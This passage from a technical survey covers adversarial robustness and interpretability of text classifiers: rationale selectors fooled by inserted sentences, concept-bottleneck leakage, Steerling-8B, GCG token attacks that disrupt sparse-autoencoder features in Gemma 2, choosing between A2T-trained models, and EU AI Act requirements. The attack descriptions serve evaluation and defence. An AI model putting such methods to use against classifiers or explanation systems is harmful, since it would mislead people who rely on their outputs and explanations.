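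|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.7 / 77.9 | 70.7 / 63.0 | 87.2 / 59.1 | 93.8 / 59.5 | 99.5 / 79.3 |
| VIB | 87.8 / 82.6 | 65.4 / 63.6 | 77.1 / 56.5 | 93.8 / 88.0 | 94.0 / 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 / 76.5 | 63.8 / 63.3 | 65.5 / 45.5 | 95.4 / 89.7 | 94.5 / 51.3 |
| VIB, human-marked | 90.2 / 81.4 | 68.7 / 63.7 | 86.5 / 56.5 | – | – |

On clean text, selection did not lower scores for beer reviews, but it lowered them by about 5 points for hotel reviews and 10 to 22 points on SQuAD. Human markings removed most of the loss on the three tasks that had them.

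Chen and colleagues measure robustness by how far the score falls under attack, and find the selecting models generally more robust on four of the five tasks. The scores under attack are less favourable to these models. Selection raised them greatly on beer reviews, and VIB also gained almost 5 points on FEVER. On MultiRC, all the models scored within a point of each other. On SQuAD and hotel reviews, the selecting models scored lower than ordinary BERT.

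The hotel task was to judge cleanliness. When the added sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected that adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". The selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described, so an attacker who knows the task can write a sentence it will select. VIB also scored lower on SQuAD when the attack came at the start of the passage (40.9) than when it came at the end (72.1).

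Training the selector on human markings made it more likely to include the attack sentence. On FEVER, with that sentence placed at the start, VIB selected it in 56% of cases and the version trained on human markings selected it in 88%. That version also lost more points under attack, but it scored higher without the attack, and the two versions' scores under attack were within about a point of each other on all three tasks.

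A simple change to the training helped more. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. VIB's accuracy under attack on FEVER rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The inserted sentences were unrelated to the passages, so the training did not require examples of the attack.

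These attacks only add text, and the added sentences were not chosen to do the most harm. Chen and colleagues expect that strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models. Selection also offers no obvious protection when an attacker replaces "tedious" with "wearisome", because the evidence itself has changed.

An attacker can also target the words a model selects as its explanation. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found that adding trigger words could change the selection while the predictions stayed the same. The models often dropped the evidence that people had marked and chose meaningless tokens or the triggers instead. Adversarial training aimed at the predictions did not significantly reduce this effect.

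### Classifying through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes

y = ψ(φ(x))

where φ turns the text x into scores for named concepts and ψ turns those scores into a label. When ψ is linear,

score of label i = Σ_j W_ij c_j + b_i

where c_j is the score of concept j, W_ij its weight for label i, and b_i a constant. The product W_ij c_j is the concept's exact contribution. If "dull pacing" scores 0.9 with a weight of 2 towards the negative label, and "good acting" scores 0.7 with a weight of −1, they contribute 1.8 and −0.7.

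The bottleneck limits accuracy because two texts with the same concept scores must get the same label. If 70% of the reviews with a certain set of scores are negative, no choice of ψ can classify more than 70% of those reviews correctly. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how well the concepts distinguish texts with different labels.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, build such a classifier from a pretrained model without human concept labels:

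1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. SST-2 gets 208 in total.
2. Score each training text on each concept by how similar their vectors are in a sentence encoder.
3. Correct the scores by setting them to zero if they are negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's true label.
4. Train the language model and a concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores.
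5. Train a linear layer from concepts to labels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

The table shows percent accuracy with RoBERTa Base as the pretrained model. For the last column, Llama 3 labelled the concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset, as a stand-in for two earlier methods. DBpedia contains descriptions of things in 14 categories.

| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Concepts, corrected | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts labelled by Llama 3 |
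|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| AG News | 95.1 | 94.5 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

With corrected scores, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on average. Without the correction, it lowers accuracy by 3.8 points and does worse than the Llama-labelled version on three of the four datasets, although the paper describes it as significantly better.

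With GPT-2 as the pretrained model, the corrected version lost at most 1.9 points. With Gemma 2 2B, it beat the ordinary model by 2.3 points on Yelp, but that ordinary model scored 96.3%, lower than the much smaller RoBERTa and GPT-2. This lead is more likely due to poor fine-tuning of the ordinary Gemma than to any benefit from concepts.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and replies that oppose it. A language model rates how well each adjective fits a post, and a small classifier learns which adjectives matter for each label. The classifier averaged a macro F1 of 0.69 over five datasets and beat the most recent published results on four. Adding ordinary transformer embeddings improved performance by 1.8% on average, so relying on adjectives alone seems to lose little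 performance. However, the comparison with other groups' results does not hold the underlying language model constant. The ratings also come from an opaque language model, a limitation noted in the paper.

A fixed list of concepts may leave out something important. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, say that standard bottlenecks give up a significant amount of accuracy, and they search for better concepts during training. Their program drops one concept and shows a language model part of the data so that it can suggest a replacement. In the simplest version, the program accepts the replacement with probability

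min(1, p(held-out labels | new concepts) / p(held-out labels | old concepts))

The held-out data can override a poor suggestion. The models often use only about five concepts. Feng and colleagues report that these models are more accurate than other interpretable methods and, in some settings, than black-box models. They also report better results on unfamiliar data.

### Leakage

A bottleneck can be accurate because of leakage, which means that its concept scores carry information that the concepts' names do not express. Suppose two reviews both praise the acting, so the true value of "good acting" is 1 for each, but only the first review is positive overall. If the concept layer scores them 0.97 and 0.93, a linear layer can multiply each score by 100 and subtract 95, which yields 2 and −2. Both reviews are then classified correctly, but "good acting" is the explanation for both the positive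 and the negative label.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)

The predicted score Ĉ_j of concept j then has more mutual information with the label Y than the true value C_j does. A score can also leak information about other concepts. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a grey breast would answer 0, while a model might give 0.2, which contains some information about the bird's other features.

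Leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It can even raise accuracy, which makes the accuracy lost to interpretability look smaller than it is.

Sun and colleagues' correction step probably causes some leakage. "Overpriced" is a concept for negative restaurant reviews, so a positive review that complains about the price gets a target of zero for it. The concept layer therefore learns to score "overpriced" partly by whether the whole review is negative. Sun and colleagues say the step fixes wrong scores, and it may fix many. But it also accounts for nearly all the difference between a bottleneck that loses 3.8 points of accuracy and one that loses 0.2. The accuracy figures don't show how much of that gain comes from better concept scores and how much from leaked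 labels.

There is some evidence that the names still describe what they label. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them complained about high prices. But in the SST-2 model, the texts that most activate "clever and unexpected humor" include a sentence about a film that relies on knees in the crotch and spit in the eye.

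Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.97 and 0.93. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says that leakage is weaker with these binary concepts but still happens. For example, a model can report a concept as present whenever doing so helps to predict the label. Concept embeddings instead give each concept a vector rather than a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that researchers proposed them to reduce the loss of accuracy, but that they tend to amplify leakage.

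*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared how much label information leaks in four designs, on a scale where 0 means no leakage. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, one with concept embeddings 0.098 and one with probabilistic concepts 0.108, in a single run of each. A fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

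A developer can also test for leakage by retraining the model with its concept labels shuffled among the training examples. The shuffled labels carry no information about the inputs, so accuracy well above chance means that information is reaching the prediction some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and one other on image models. A bottleneck built without human concept labels leaked strongly because its last layer predicted the class from continuous concept scores. Sun and colleagues' text classifiers also use continuous scores and no human concept labels, which is a reason to run the same test on them.

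Information can also bypass the concepts. For generating text, Sun and colleagues place extra unnamed units beside the concept layer, because no list of concepts could cover everything needed to generate text. Training then has to remove concept information from these units. They tested this by raising one concept's score and measuring how often the generated text matched that concept. On DBpedia, the match rate was 0.76 with the removal step and 0.21 without it. Both versions recognised concepts with over 99% accuracy, so without the removal step the model could identify a concept correctly and still generate text mostly without using it.

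### Steerling-8B

The largest test of a built-in bottleneck is Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs, the company that built it, also wrote the report on it. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, and it has over 33,000 named concepts. Its representation at each position is the sum of three vectors, so the score of an output token y also has three parts:

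score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned, and ε is an uninterpreted remainder. W_y is the output vector for the token.

To estimate the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and concept-based models with compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. They fitted the lowest loss L at each budget C with

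L = a · C^α

Adding concepts changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for models that predict the next token and from −0.053 to −0.072 for models like Steerling. The report calls this a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

Because the fitted exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute. If the fits are right, multiplying the compute by 1,000 lowers the concept models' loss by about 7% relative to the ordinary next-token models, and by about 12% in the other family, so the concept models would be catching up. Madsen and colleagues warn that this trend is probably too steep, because the concept library is so large that it handicaps the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling. The claim that the gap does not grow is therefore better supported than any estimate of how fast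 it shrinks.

Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These models also differ from Steerling in data and architecture, so the concept module's effect on the score may be larger or smaller than this gap. A fairer test would be to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data with the same compute as Steerling.

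The model is also only partly interpretable. The concept module contributes about 88% of the size of the model's output scores, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder ε because dropping it reduced capability in small-scale tests. A strict bottleneck would therefore have reduced capability more than the published model did.

To limit leakage, the training replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones before computing the output, every time at first and about half the time later. This leaves less opportunity for the predicted scores to carry extra information. Even so, the named and unnamed parts overlapped more in the last third of pretraining. At that stage, about a third of the concepts that Madsen and colleagues tried to switch on never activated. They attribute this to the lack of such interventions in pretraining, and they added a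 training phase that includes them.

Steerling generates text, so its results provide little direct evidence about a classifier with two labels. A sentiment task needs far fewer concepts, which makes a strict bottleneck more practical.

### Attacks on concept layers

An attacker who wants to change the label has to change the concept scores. In a linear model that prefers label a to label b, a swap of words changes the answer if

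Σ_j (W_bj − W_aj) · Δc_j > score of a − score of b

where Δc_j is the change in concept j. A bottleneck could help by ignoring changes in the text that affect no concept. It could also hurt, if a few concepts have large weights and the encoder beneath them is easy to fool.

Image studies disagree about whether a concept bottleneck makes a model more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same kind of network. They altered generated pictures either smoothly or by switching attributes on and off. On pictures of birds, the bottleneck changed its answer more often at every strength of alteration, but only one of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Zhang and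 colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because some measured the stability of the label and others that of the concepts, and they conclude that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity without reliably reducing it.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, reports that tiny changes to the concept scores can make a concept bottleneck model misclassify birds, and that a new training penalty raises the smallest change that causes an error from 0.46 to over 4,200 while reducing accuracy by 2.2%. The figure of 4,200 cannot be right, because the model has 312 concepts with scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7. If the model classifies birds of two species correctly, replacing one bird's scores with the other's changes the answer, and the size of that change is at most 17.7. The experiment also covers only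 15 species, so it is weak evidence for both the attack and the defence.

Human concept labels can provide some protection against manipulated explanations. *Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulated networks that explain a decision by comparing an image with stored examples, and made those explanations misleading. The same manipulation does not work on standard concept bottlenecks, because their training ties each concept to a label. Bottlenecks whose concepts come from another model lack this constraint, and the paper suggests them as a more promising target for manipulation.

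For text, the closest evidence comes from attacks on the features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model's activations. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a version of the gradient-based GCG attack to change or add one token in texts of 5 to 30 tokens, then counted how many of the most active features stayed the same. In Gemma 2 9B, a single token could reduce this overlap to 20–30%. The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual features it targeted.

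The language model's own activity changed much less. A simple classifier using that activity could still identify harmful requests, for example, and its miss rate was at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals. Much of the fragility therefore seems to come from the autoencoder. But the classifier tested only one broad concept per dataset, so some of the feature changes may reflect real changes in meaning.

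Even replacing a word with a non-adversarial synonym preserved only 66% to 73% of the top features. But it never switched the individual features under test on or off, so the strongest activations were more reliable than the full list. These autoencoders are separate from the model, so changes in their activations do not affect its output. In a classifier that used such features as its bottleneck, the same instability could change the predicted label.

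None of these attack studies tests a concept bottleneck that classifies text. Sun and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on accuracy, efficiency and faithfulness but not under attack, and Steerling's four interpretability measures don't cover attacks. It is therefore unknown whether a text classifier with named concepts is easier or harder to fool than an ordinary one. A developer could find out by building both from the same pretrained model, running TextFooler on each, and recording changes in the concept scores as well as the label. Even if the label stayed the same, an attack that changed the named concept from "overpriced" to "generous portions" would mislead anyone who relies on the explanation.

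## Deciding between candidates on all three measures

Yoo and Qi's IMDB results can serve as an example of how a developer might choose between several trained classifiers. They cover clean accuracy, robustness to attacks and word rankings for the same four models: ordinary BERT and RoBERTa, and a version of each trained with A2T, which adds texts with swapped synonyms to the training set.

### Four models on IMDB

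| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler success (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.97 | 85.0 | 14.1 | 7.78 |
| BERT-A2T | 94.49 | 66.0 | 32.1 | 10.74 |
| RoBERTa | 95.26 | 95.2 | 4.6 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa-A2T | 95.57 | 82.4 | 16.8 | 0.43 |

The after-attack accuracies are estimates, calculated as clean accuracy times (1 − success rate). This assumes the success rate covers only texts the model classified correctly before the attack. Yoo and Qi define the rate as successful attacks divided by total attacks, which does not specify whether the total includes texts the model had already misclassified. If it does, and none of those texts counts as a success, after-attack accuracy is 28.5% for BERT-A2T and 13.2% for RoBERTa-A2T, but the order of the four models stays the same.

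Each A2T model beats its ordinary version on all three measures, so the choice is between the two A2T models. RoBERTa-A2T is 1.1 points more accurate on ordinary reviews, while BERT-A2T is 15.3 points more accurate under attack and has a much higher AOPC.

### How the choice of attack changes the answer

The study uses six attacks, including TextFooler and PSO. PSO succeeds on 43.8% of texts against BERT, 16.5% against BERT-A2T, 34.8% against RoBERTa and 12.9% against RoBERTa-A2T. The table shows after-attack accuracy, in percent, converted from the success rates for all six attacks.

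| Attack | BERT | BERT-A2T | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 14.1 | 32.1 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| PWWS | 11.7 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| BAE | 37.1 | 50.4 | 32.9 | 41.3 |
| A2T-MLM | 22.0 | 36.2 | 17.6 | 28.9 |
| A2T | 53.7 | 82.5 | 62.6 | 83.7 |
| PSO | 52.8 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 83.2 |

Under PSO, RoBERTa-A2T leads on both clean accuracy and robustness, so the trade-off between the two disappears. Under TextFooler, the more accurate model is easier to fool, so two studies of the same four models and reviews would reach opposite conclusions if each used only one of these attacks.

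BERT-A2T leads by 7 to 15 points under four of the six attacks, and RoBERTa-A2T leads by 1 to 4 points under the other two. If an attacker could use any of the six, worst-case accuracy would be at most 27.5% for BERT-A2T and 14.9% for RoBERTa-A2T. These limits favour BERT-A2T, but the true worst-case accuracy of either model could be lower.

Some of BERT-A2T's lead may come from invalid examples, in which the swapped words change the correct label. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa looks weaker than BERT under A2T-MLM because it labels more of these examples correctly. Before relying on BERT-A2T's lead, a developer should have people check a sample of the successful attacks on each model. If the share of invalid examples is about the same for both, BERT-A2T remains the more robust.

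If the main risk is unfamiliar text rather than an attacker, RoBERTa-A2T is the better choice. On Yelp reviews, which none of these models saw in fine-tuning, it scored 94.4%, compared with 92.5% for BERT-A2T.

### Why AOPC should not decide between BERT and RoBERTa

If PSO is the expected attack, BERT-A2T still leads only on AOPC, at 10.74 against 0.43. That lead is a poor reason to choose it, because the highest possible AOPC differs between models.

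One cause is the way a model combines its evidence. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two small models that each have four inputs and output 1 when all four are present. The OR model adds 0.7 to its output if either of the first two inputs is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. The AND model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. Removing the inputs one at a time in the best possible order produces cumulative drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 in the OR model's output. These average 0.6, so no explanation of that model can score higher, however faithful it is. The AND model's output drops by 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925.

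A long film review often repeats its verdict in different words. If RoBERTa needs only one of those words to classify the review, deleting ten may barely affect its confidence, even if LIME ranked them perfectly. RoBERTa's near-zero scores may also come from a measurement error. To include faithfulness in the decision, the developer would have to measure normalised AOPC, which accounts for the range of scores each model can reach.

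### Sampling error and variation between training runs

Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, and a different sample would have given slightly different success rates. For a rate p measured on n texts,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of BERT-A2T's 66% on 1,000 texts is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 63% to 69%.

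If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table uses this formula to compare the success rates of the two A2T models.

| Attack | Difference in success rate (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.4 | 1.9 |
| PSO | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the difference under TextFooler. The difference under PSO is just over twice its standard error, which is much weaker evidence.

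Clean accuracy is measured more precisely because the IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews. RoBERTa-A2T leads BERT-A2T by 1.08 points, which is more than five times the standard error of the difference. It leads ordinary RoBERTa by 0.31 points, which is less than twice the standard error of that difference, so A2T training may not have improved RoBERTa's clean accuracy.

Training adds another source of variation. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the examples, can produce models with different weaknesses. If s is the standard deviation between runs and R is the number of runs, the standard error of their average on the same test texts is

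√(p(1 − p) / n + s² / R)

Yoo and Qi trained each model with three seeds but did not report the spread, s. An assumed value of 3 points is not extreme, since two nearly identical ways of training an LSTM differed by 4 points under TextFooler in Chen and Ji's experiments. With that value, the standard error for BERT-A2T rises from 1.5 to 2.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two A2T models rises to 3.1 points under TextFooler and 2.9 under PSO. BERT-A2T's advantage under TextFooler is still clear, but RoBERTa-A2T's advantage under PSO could easily be chance.

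A developer comparing training methods needs several runs of each, because more test texts would not remove the variation between runs. A developer about to release one particular model should attack that model, because its robustness may differ from the average across runs.

### Three ways to choose

One rule is to set minimum requirements and rank the models that meet them. Suppose a developer requires at least 94% clean accuracy and 15% accuracy under TextFooler, then picks the model with the highest clean accuracy. Both A2T models qualify, and the developer picks RoBERTa-A2T. If the TextFooler requirement is 20%, only BERT-A2T qualifies.

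Small errors can change whether a model passes when its score is near a threshold. Ordinary BERT misses the 94% requirement by 0.03 points, much less than its standard error. RoBERTa-A2T passes the 15% requirement with 16.8%, but its 95% interval extends down to about 14.5%. Requiring the whole interval to lie above the minimum is safer. The developer should also fix the minimums before testing, because it is easy to choose a threshold afterwards that favours a preferred model. An advantage of this rule is that it can reject every candidate.

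A Pareto frontier needs no thresholds, but it may leave several models to choose from. Both A2T models are on the frontier for clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, but only RoBERTa-A2T is on it when PSO replaces TextFooler.

The result also depends on which candidates the developer includes. Yoo and Qi trained another RoBERTa on A2T-MLM examples. It has a clean accuracy of 94.71% and keeps about 25.7% under TextFooler, so it falls between the two A2T models on both measures and joins the frontier. Under BAE it keeps about 54.6%, so it beats BERT-A2T on both clean accuracy and robustness. However, BAE and A2T-MLM choose substitutes in the same way, so the BAE result may not reflect general robustness.

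A weighted sum always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on each measure's scale as well as its weight. In the table, clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler have equal weight. Rescaling sets the worst score on each measure to 0 and the best to 1.

| Scale | BERT-A2T | RoBERTa-A2T |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 63.3 | 56.2 |
| Rescaled over all four models | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Rescaled without ordinary RoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.58 |

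With plain percentages, BERT-A2T ranks first because the models differ far more under attack than on clean text. Rescaling enlarges the small differences in clean accuracy, so RoBERTa-A2T ranks first instead. Removing ordinary RoBERTa, which nobody would choose, puts BERT-A2T first again because the lowest score under attack rises from 4.6% to 14.1%.

The weights are easier to defend if they describe something real. If a share a of incoming texts comes from attackers as capable as TextFooler, then

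expected accuracy = (1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × after-attack accuracy

If attackers send a fraction a of the texts, BERT-A2T has the higher expected accuracy when a × 15.3 > (1 − a) × 1.08, or when a is more than about 6.6%. If a mistake on an attacked text is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary text, the threshold drops to about 0.7%. With PSO, RoBERTa-A2T has the higher expected accuracy for every value of a.

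### Choosing a spam filter

Spammers try to evade filters, so robustness to attack matters more for a spam filter than for most classifiers. Explanations can help the developer find faults, but they need not affect the choice of model.

Minimum requirements suit this case well because a missed spam message is a nuisance, while a blocked legitimate message may be an invoice or a job offer. The developer can limit the share of legitimate messages that the filter may block and adjust each candidate's confidence threshold to meet that limit. The attacks need to alter only spam, and the developer can then choose the candidate that catches the most altered spam.

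A strict limit requires a large test set. If the filter may block one legitimate message in 1,000, a test with 1,000 messages has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the limit itself. With 100,000 messages, the standard error falls to 0.01 points.

For altered spam, worst-case accuracy is more useful than an average. The tests should include misspellings, look-alike symbols and added harmless text as well as synonym swaps. The IMDB results for the six attacks favour BERT-A2T, but they may not apply to spam. Howe and colleagues found that larger models were more robust on IMDB but not on spam. The developer therefore has to repeat the comparison on real messages, and again as spammers change their methods.

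### Choosing a classifier that must justify its decisions

Suppose a university wants a classifier to help sort applicants' personal statements, and rejected applicants may ask for reasons. A weighted sum of the three measures would be a poor way to choose a model, because high accuracy could make up for misleading explanations. The university should first rule out any model whose explanations fall below a minimum standard.

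The IMDB figures don't show whether either A2T model would meet such a standard. The developer could measure normalised AOPC, retrain each model with new seeds to see whether the same words still rank highest, and check whether harmless edits change the explanation. Models that pass could then be required to reach a minimum accuracy under attack, since applicants may learn which phrases the classifier scores highly. The developer could choose the remaining model with the highest clean accuracy.

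How strict the standard should be depends on how people use the explanation. If staff read every statement and use the highlighted words only as a guide, an imperfect word ranking may be acceptable. If the explanation is the official reason for a rejection, it should describe what produced the decision. In that case, a select-then-predict model or a concept bottleneck is worth adding to the candidates, provided the developer also checks for leakage. If no candidate passes, the university should leave the decision to people.

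### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include some products covered by safety law, such as medical devices, and systems that pose a significant risk of harm in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give university admission decisions as an example. A spam filter would normally belong to neither group.

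*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not prescribe an explanation method or a minimum score for faithfulness.

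*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's text, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its output. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples.

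The legal terms differ from those in the research literature. Nolte and colleagues interpret "robustness" in Article 15 as resilience to unintentional causes, such as distribution shift, and "cybersecurity" as resilience to deliberate attacks. In the IMDB comparison, accuracy on Yelp reviews would therefore be evidence of robustness, and accuracy under TextFooler evidence of cybersecurity. A provider that reported only one would leave out part of what the law covers. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the requirements apply to the whole system, whereas most researchers test only the model. A provider would therefore have to test the classifier together with any spelling checker or human review used with it.

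Neither article specifies how much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness, or which attacks to test. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and a system that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. For now, providers have to justify their own choice of tests and thresholds.

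The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a provider who later retrains a classifier to resist attacks would need to consider whether the retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
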